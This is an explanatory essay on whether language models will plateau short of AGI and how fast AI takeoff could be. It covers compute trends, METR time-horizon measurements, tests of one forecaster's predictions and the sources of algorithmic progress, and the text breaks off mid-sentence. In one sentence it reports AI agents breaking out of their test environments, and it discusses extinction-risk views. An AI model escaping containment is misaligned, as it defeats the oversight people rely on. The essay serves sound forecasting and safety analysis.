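# AI Plateaus, Unexpected Breakthroughs and the Speed of Takeoff

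## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that first learn to predict text and then, through further training, learn to follow instructions, write software and work through long problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Several companies that build LLMs are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. People disagree about whether LLMs can get that far. Many expect them to stop short of AGI, an outcome often called a plateau. Some of those people conclude that the dangers of AGI, which in the most pessimistic view include human extinction, are remote.

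Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a popular objection to concern about AI: LLMs cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a different basic recipe for building AI), and is therefore too far off to worry about now. The post disputes the last step without challenging the claim that LLMs cannot become AGI.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who does expect LLMs to fall short, had already complained about the same step. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) gives two examples. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might, and took this to discredit the whole worry about AI doom. Byrnes replies that people would then build the AI with the robot body. Sarah Constantin, in "Why I am not an AI doomer", grants that AGI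 is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is hard and perhaps impossible. Constantin disputes only that this will happen soon and through bigger LLMs, so the only reassurance in the essay is that AGI is further away.

The best-known critics of LLMs are poor examples of the inference. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that AI agents had recently broken out of their test environments because the containment was badly designed. But he does not put human-level AI in the distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and people checked, quotes his 2024 remark that it would take "several years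 if not a decade", and notes that he thought it could take much longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 mainly because nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He still expects that superintelligence will "presumably" arrive eventually (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

If AGI needs a new paradigm, it cannot arrive until that paradigm exists. Concluding that the wait will be long and that nothing dangerous can happen in the meantime requires two more premises, that new paradigms come slowly and that AI weaker than AGI is harmless.

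How slowly a new paradigm arrives depends partly on how much of the current approach it has to replace. Astral Codex Ten expects AGI to keep neural networks and probably deep learning (training networks with many layers), in which case the missing step may be no bigger than the one that produced LLMs. In 2023, Byrnes felt fairly safe ruling out that year and probably the next, and thought 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that did not yet exist. "Slowly" also has to cover the time between finding a new paradigm and building something dangerous with it, which could be short even after a long search.

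Sarma and colleagues point out that AI short of AGI may not be harmless, since it could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. For that reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their safety rules to particular dangerous abilities. A defender of the inference can reply that "danger" meant only extinction or the loss of human control. That makes the premise easier to defend, but the conclusion then gives no reassurance about other harms.

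### How an LLM is made

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The usual design is the transformer, which lets the network draw on all the earlier text in a passage when it predicts what comes next. Developers feed it huge amounts of human writing, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the actual next token had received probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. During this stage, called pretraining, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because they all help with prediction.

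A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies and on human judgements about which of two replies is better. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and is trained to make similar attempts more likely. This works best when a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as when choosing a new research direction.

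*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can still do better by spending longer on a problem: writing out intermediate steps, trying several approaches, looking up documents or running other programs. But it does not retain what it learns from a week on the job the way a new employee would. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models, along with very long contexts and robust planning.

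### Compute and paradigms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, or the stock of chips that can supply it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by about 2.5. Together these account for a roughly fourfold yearly rise in the compute used in the largest training runs. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain.

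A paradigm is the whole recipe for an AI system: the architecture (the design of the network, such as the transformer), the training objective, the data, and the way the system runs and learns in use. The boundary between paradigms is partly a matter of convention, and the inference from plateau to safety depends on it more than it may appear to. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. But they class the best-known missing ingredients, including lasting memory and continual learning, as evolutions of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. Someone can therefore agree that today's LLMs will never be AGI and still expect AGI to arrive without a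 paradigm shift.

A reader's comment under Byrnes's post makes a similar point by distinguishing claims that sound alike. One is that the same transformer language model, only bigger, will never be AGI. Another is that no transformer trained to predict language will be, though one trained on other data or with another objective might. A third is that the problem lies in combining a language model with a transformer, so a language model with a different architecture or training process might still become AGI. Today's systems already add reinforcement learning and long reasoning to text prediction, so the first claim, which is only about size, no longer has much bearing on them.

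### When, how fast, and by which paradigm

People who argue about plateaus tend to mix up the date an ability arrives, how fast ability rises afterwards, and the paradigm that delivers it. Any combination is possible. LLMs might reach AGI in 2029 and then improve slowly for a decade because experiments and building chip factories take time. A new paradigm might arrive only in 2045 and go from human level to far beyond it within months. People who infer safety from a plateau treat an answer about the paradigm as an answer about the date, and they ignore speed. Speed determines how long people have to react once the new kind of AI exists, and some preparations may have to wait until then. Byrnes suspects that with better algorithms, the compute behind GPT-4, a 2023 model, would be plenty for world-changing AI, and perhaps far more than enough. If so, AI that arrives late could still advance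 abruptly.

A timeline is a forecast of the date, properly expressed as a probability distribution, for example 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2038 and 80 per cent by 2060. It means little until the forecaster names the ability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. The earliest of these moments can matter most for safety, since a system can do harm before it is widely available.

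Definitions of AGI vary too. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on most cognitive tasks, while Sarma and colleagues require performance at human level or above on most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for it, requiring the system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

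### Measuring takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one. Any estimate of it depends on both levels. For example, the climb from a median person to a single brilliant scientist is much shorter than the climb to ten thousand experts.

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, considers this close to common usage. But AI is likely to surpass people in some fields long before others, so "human level" may not refer to any particular moment from which to start measuring. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that collects rival definitions,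 describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to avoid this problem by tracking how quickly AI's share of economic activity rises.

A different approach counts research effort. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, uses similar units when it describes how many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. If AI systems do most of the research, two levels can be close together in time and still have a great deal of research between them.

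The third common measure is economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would involve extraordinarily fast growth by historical standards.

These measures can disagree about the same history. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, another forum post, imagines that AI work substitutes perfectly for human work and that AI output triples every year. Fix human output at 100 units, and the economy develops like this:

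| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output stays on its trend throughout, so anyone tracking it could have predicted each row. It grows from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years, so in calendar time the takeoff lasts years rather than days. By Christiano's test, however, the takeoff is fast, because total output doubles in a single year, between years 4 and 5, after growing by only 98 per cent over the previous four years. Had AI output grown 2.9 times a year instead of 3, the matching four-year gain would have been 108 per cent and the takeoff would count as slow. Measuring by research effort gives another result, because if AI systems did much of the research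 along the way, those five years might contain twenty years' worth of work at the old pace.

Real economies have frictions that the example leaves out. One commenter on the same post expects some plausible measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mostly on how heavily they weight AI research relative to other mental work. Economic growth also doesn't capture progress that stays inside a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which ability climbs quickly within a company while the wider economy hardly changes, so outsiders see little until the company releases something. Output alone is therefore a poor guide to warning time, and calendar time and research effort matter more.

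### Where AI stands in December 2026

LLMs are still improving quickly. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, and on its original chart that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still rising exponentially. AI has also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues note that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024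 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's own research work probably causing most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Models still struggle with judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful, and Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

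## What it means for current AI to plateau

In June 2026 Steven Byrnes added a correction to his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, saying that he stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He had meant that LLMs might improve indefinitely at some things while staying bad at others, and that these others are important enough to keep LLMs from transforming the world. He gave the example of chess engines, which keep getting better. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023, but no chess engine is going to take over the world, however much they improve.

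People use "plateau" for at least four claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the rest untouched.

| Kind of plateau | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat scores | LLMs have stopped improving on tests of ability, or soon will | Scores that keep rising on tests with room at the top |
| Scarce inputs | Progress slows because compute, money or data stop growing | Undiminished progress after those inputs level off |
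| Missing ability | LLMs keep improving, but something AGI needs never comes | An LLM that has the ability in question |
| Prohibitive cost | LLMs could reach AGI, but at a price nobody will pay | A steep fall in the price of a given level of ability |

Chess engines are an example of missing ability, but the wrong test can make this look like flat scores. Byrnes imagines a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. If an engine improves from solving 80 per cent of the puzzles to solving all of them, but never answers a trivia question correctly, its overall score rises from 40 to 50 per cent and stays there. Anyone who saw only the overall scores would think that progress had stopped at that point, but the engine couldn't answer the trivia questions while its score was rising either.

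Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. AI has no such scale. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent on a benchmark can be described as a gain of five points or as a halving of errors, and the benchmark can't show which description better reflects the underlying ability.

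The claim about a missing ability is the hardest to test, because its defenders can name another ability whenever an LLM acquires the first. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He listed observations that would change his mind, but one reader complained that they amounted to LLMs already being AGI. Another reader defended the list, arguing that AI researchers have often wrongly thought that a task required general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter did about chess, so the only safe tests left are ones close to AGI itself. That reader accepted that people may therefore not be able to tell that AGI is imminent until the last moment.

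### How much of AI the claim covers

In 2023 Byrnes sorted the possible routes to world-changing AI into categories and gave LLMs a low chance, mainly for theoretical reasons. He also gave a low chance to a broader category, though he was nervous about dismissing it because it included many possibilities he hadn't thought of. He thought the most likely route used neural networks that differ from today's deep ones, as the brain's do, and suspected that no other full-time researcher on extinction risk from AI agreed. Ruthenis makes a much narrower claim. He rules out the known ways of improving LLMs, but allows that the approach that finally works might be a slight tweak to the LLM architecture. If somebody adds a new kind of memory to a transformer next year and gets AGI, Byrnes's expectation will have been wrong, but Ruthenis could still be right about the old methods.

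Reinforcement learning has made it harder to say which models count as current AI. Byrnes already believed in 2023 that AI would need reinforcement learning to become dangerous. He did not count the fine-tuning of chatbots on human preferences, because reinforcement learning is far more central to how the brain learns. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of training, using tasks whose results a program can check. In 2026 a reader objected that Byrnes had not made clear whether "LLMs" included models trained this way on a great variety of tasks. The reader argued that if LLMs do become AGI, it will be through such training, so the limits of plain text predictors hardly matter. Byrnes answered that "LLM" now includes models with this training, and that he still expects them to fall short.

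A commenter on the 2023 post objected to defining general intelligence by ability, and argued that a child is generally intelligent while a calculator is not, however well it calculates. The commenter thought that transformer language models had the wrong structure for general intelligence but would still transform the world, and feared that some people already knew most of what AGI requires.

Genewein and colleagues count recurrent memory, and architectures that can process very long inputs efficiently, as evolutions of the current paradigm. A paradigm shift might involve networks that signal in spikes as neurons do, analogue computing, or reinforcement learning from the start of training instead of text prediction. This distinction is hard to apply to LeCun's proposed alternative to LLMs, a system that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, without predicting tokens.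 Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible shifts, but also describe learned internal world models as a research direction within the current paradigm. LeCun could therefore be right about what current AI lacks even if the companies he criticises are the ones that develop it.

Surveys of researchers have the same ambiguity. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. A respondent who expected companies to add continual learning within three years, and to have AGI soon after, could honestly have given that answer. Doubts about scaling are also compatible with earlier forecasts for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys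 of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

### Reasons for expecting a ceiling

Byrnes divides people who expect a plateau into two groups. Some have a theory of what AGI needs and think LLMs lack it. Others extrapolate and conclude that the world will run out of data or compute before LLMs reach AGI. Byrnes is mostly in the first group, but he keeps the details of his theory private because publishing them might bring AGI closer if they are right. Outsiders therefore cannot assess his case and have to rely on other people's reasons.

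One reason current AI might plateau is that LLMs imitate human text. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun argues that models that produce text token by token can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. Ruthenis thinks LLMs can solve only problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, and close variants of those problems. This would explain why a model can do one task but fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do both.

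The best reply is that imitation is only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning rewards an answer for working, whether or not a person would have written it, so a model can discover methods that are not in its training text. That text also cannot contain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. Ruthenis could say that a new proof built from familiar techniques is still close to old ones, but the same is true of most human mathematics. This reply is weaker against LeCun's point about the senses, because mathematics requires no contact with the physical world.

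Marcus's doubts extend to deep learning as a whole. Critics like him say that neural networks are brittle and do not understand causes, and some want to combine them with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. LLMs already do some of this. When a model writes a proof in Lean, a program that follows exact rules checks it, and models routinely write and run code when they need precision. Marcus can fairly count these successes as evidence for hybrids, but they also show that developers could build useful hybrids around an LLM without first finding a replacement for it.

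Continual learning is a harder problem. If a model keeps training while it is in use, updates that teach it something new can overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers work around this by letting the model keep notes and search them later. Whether notes are enough depends on the job. They can record that a client dislikes long reports, but a surgeon's or a negotiator's skill is harder to write down. Genewein and colleagues reply that a very large research community is working on the problem, which is a reason to expect progress but doesn't show that a solution is near.

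Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. They also need far more examples. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20, and a model trained on ten trillion words has processed nearly 70,000 times as many. One answer is that a developer pays for the training once and can then run any number of copies. Inefficient learning is therefore only an expense where examples are plentiful, but it limits what a model can learn where they are scarce. For example, no company can run ten thousand five-year research programmes to teach a model which ones are worth starting.

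Ordinary text may soon become scarce too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade, and Sutskever warned researchers in December 2024 that there is only one internet. Models can generate new training data by attempting problems and keeping the solutions that pass a check, which works well for code and mathematics. Without a reliable check, models that train on their own output risk getting worse. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether stronger models would have this problem.

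### Ruthenis's predictions after 21 months

*A Bear Case* is a good test of these arguments because Ruthenis made specific predictions in March 2025. He still expected someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of its discovery.

He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern, with subtle gains in quality and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. At first this looked reasonable. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but in August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps, even with GPT-5. The prediction has since come to look wrong.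 However, it was about larger pretraining runs, and developers have put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning instead, so nobody has properly tested what pretraining alone would have achieved.

Ruthenis's predictions were least accurate on mathematics. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, but thought it might take years. Models took somewhat longer than his main guess, but had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's scoring of AI forecasts. Ruthenis also expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and that reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that go against this, including the Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and a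 proof that solutions to one version of the equations for fluid flow, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, can break down in finite time. A single batch of AI work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean.

These results matter more because Ruthenis had made an exception for them. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. AI has not literally solved mathematics, which still has open problems, but it has come close enough that his original argument no longer gives much support to his later predictions.

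He wrote that agents working on software broke down once a codebase became complex enough. Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translation suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The example refutes a general claim about size and complexity, but it is little evidence of how AI would do on projects where nobody knows yet what the software should do.

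Ruthenis's prediction about reinforcement learning has held up better. He expected it to make LLMs reliable in certain settings but not to help much where success is hard to verify. The evidence from METR is mixed. None of the AI-designed evaluations was useful to METR's staff, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are graded "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving at a task that calls for judgement, whether or not reinforcement learning is the cause. Ruthenis had expected the evidence to rule out the alternatives to his view by the end of 2025, but it did not.

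### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely cited evidence that LLMs are not flattening out is METR's measure of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, its estimate of the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. If *t* is the human time, the curve has roughly this form:

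p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 27 hours and β equal to 1 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, 95 per cent on tasks of 1.4 hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of 16 minutes. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says an unsupervised commercial product needs a success rate between 95 and 99.9 per cent. A developer who checks every result and discards the failures can get a lot of use out of a model that succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

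A horizon does not mean that the model has even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Ruthenis described this kind of unevenness.

METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as Sarma and colleagues report. (The four months that Newsroom America gives for the original chart is closer to the recent pace.) In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November. Converted to yearly growth, the estimates look like this:

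| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates were already imprecise near that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast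 for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast, though the two are only loosely comparable because the tasks changed.

The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that remains untested.

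In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons thus required less improvement in AI than it seemed to. This does not explain the growth since March 2025, which took place above 30 minutes.

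Other evidence points to faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on this index has been about twice as fast since early 2024, roughly when developers began training models to reason at length. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's pace on the index has about doubled again since October 2025. The claim that LLM scores have already gone flat is false. Lewis's warning about scales applies to the index too, but several measures with different weaknesses would have to mislead in the same direction to hide a present stall.

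Growth in time horizons could still flatten soon. METR considers an S-shaped curve a poor fit to its data because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. If horizons followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about half a working year, growth at 27 hours would be only 2.7 per cent slower than with no ceiling, far too little for METR to detect. The slowdown would become obvious only around the time horizons got halfway to the ceiling, about a year and a half later.

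### If money or data run short

Horizons have grown while spending has grown, so their growth is little evidence of what happens when spending stops growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year. If hardware spending levelled off and the other trends continued, that factor would fall to 4.5, and a thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years instead of 2.9. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test better algorithms, so their progress might slow as well. Even so, the effect of a freeze in spending would be closer to a long delay than a halt.

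*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that progress would slow that year or the next, for a related reason. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the training budget, a developer can multiply it by ten without much increasing the total. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Since the later stages of training have already caught up with pretraining, this easy source of growth should be running out. METR's trend had not slowed by November, perhaps partly because AI now helps with the research, but the prediction runs through 2027. The post gave a median of three years to AGI despite predicting this slowdown.

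A plateau caused by high costs would probably be temporary. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, and an AGI that was a thousand times too expensive to use would become affordable in five years. But the estimate only applies to AI that has already been built. If each further step towards AGI required vastly more expensive training, developers might never pay for the last one, even if running AI became much cheaper. Nobody can check whether training costs will rise that much until someone builds an AGI or comes much closer to it.

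### Real work and the missing ability

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI's work inside their companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

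A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag the extrapolations by about a year and a half. If it doubled every seven months, it would take three years to reach their current level. Only a much slower rate would make the lag something like a plateau. Ramez Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which supports the sceptics. But four months is a short period, and part of the gap comes from the extrapolations, which estimate horizons from the Epoch index. METR's work on other kinds of task found similar exponential growth from different starting levels.

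*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

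These shortfalls are large, and benchmark scores evidently miss some of what makes work good. But a model that reaches 82 per cent of an employee's standard falls only partly short, unlike a chess engine asked about sport, which scores zero and will continue to. To tell whether an ability is improving slowly or missing, researchers need to repeat such tests over several generations of models. So far METR has one encouraging comparison, the improvement in designing evaluations, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

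So current AI may still be missing an ability, but there are fewer candidates than in early 2025. Long chains of exact reasoning and the discovery of new mathematics are no longer plausible candidates. Judgement about which research is worth doing still is, and learning on the job is a stronger candidate because METR's measure barely tests it. METR compares the models it tests with a new employee or outside contractor who knows the field but not the project. A model could reach a horizon of a year on such tasks and still be unable to learn what a permanent employee would learn in that year.

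## How large past breakthroughs were

If LLMs lack an ability such as learning on the job, someone will have to find the idea that supplies it. The ideas behind today's LLMs give some guide to how much difference a single idea can make.

Researchers usually measure an idea by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches a given result with a tenth of the compute that the old method needed, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. A developer can take this as a saving, or keep spending the same amount and get the model that the old method would have produced with ten times the compute. Hence the formula for effective compute:

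effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that between 2014 and 2023 the physical compute behind language models grew about a millionfold and efficiency improved about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, credit is usually divided in proportion to their logarithms, which gives physical compute 58 per cent. The efficiency factor also includes better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is a little misleading.

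A compute multiplier cannot measure an idea that lets AI do something new, because no amount of compute would have let the old method reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) puts long reasoning, tool use, image handling and training on human preferences in this category. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to models of research in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore tracks capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, separately from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An idea that gave AI continual learning might greatly increase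 capability while adding little to efficiency.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters), replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

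Most components made little difference. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the rule that decides how far to shift each parameter, cut it by 1.67, and a better way of marking each word's position cut it by 1.44. The choice of schedule for slowing down learning made a difference of less than 5 per cent. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the move to transformers from the design that preceded them, gives a total of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9. Testing parts one at a time therefore makes each look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

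That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether some ideas save more as models grow. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a curve of this form to the best results:

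error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which sets how fast the rest of the error falls, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the removable error by about 19 per cent for a transformer and 14 per cent for an LSTM. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the transformer at a fairly poor level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. A transformer without four of its later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed how it scaled.

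The other idea whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Under their formula, ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. The correction made little difference in small training runs and more in large ones.

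Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

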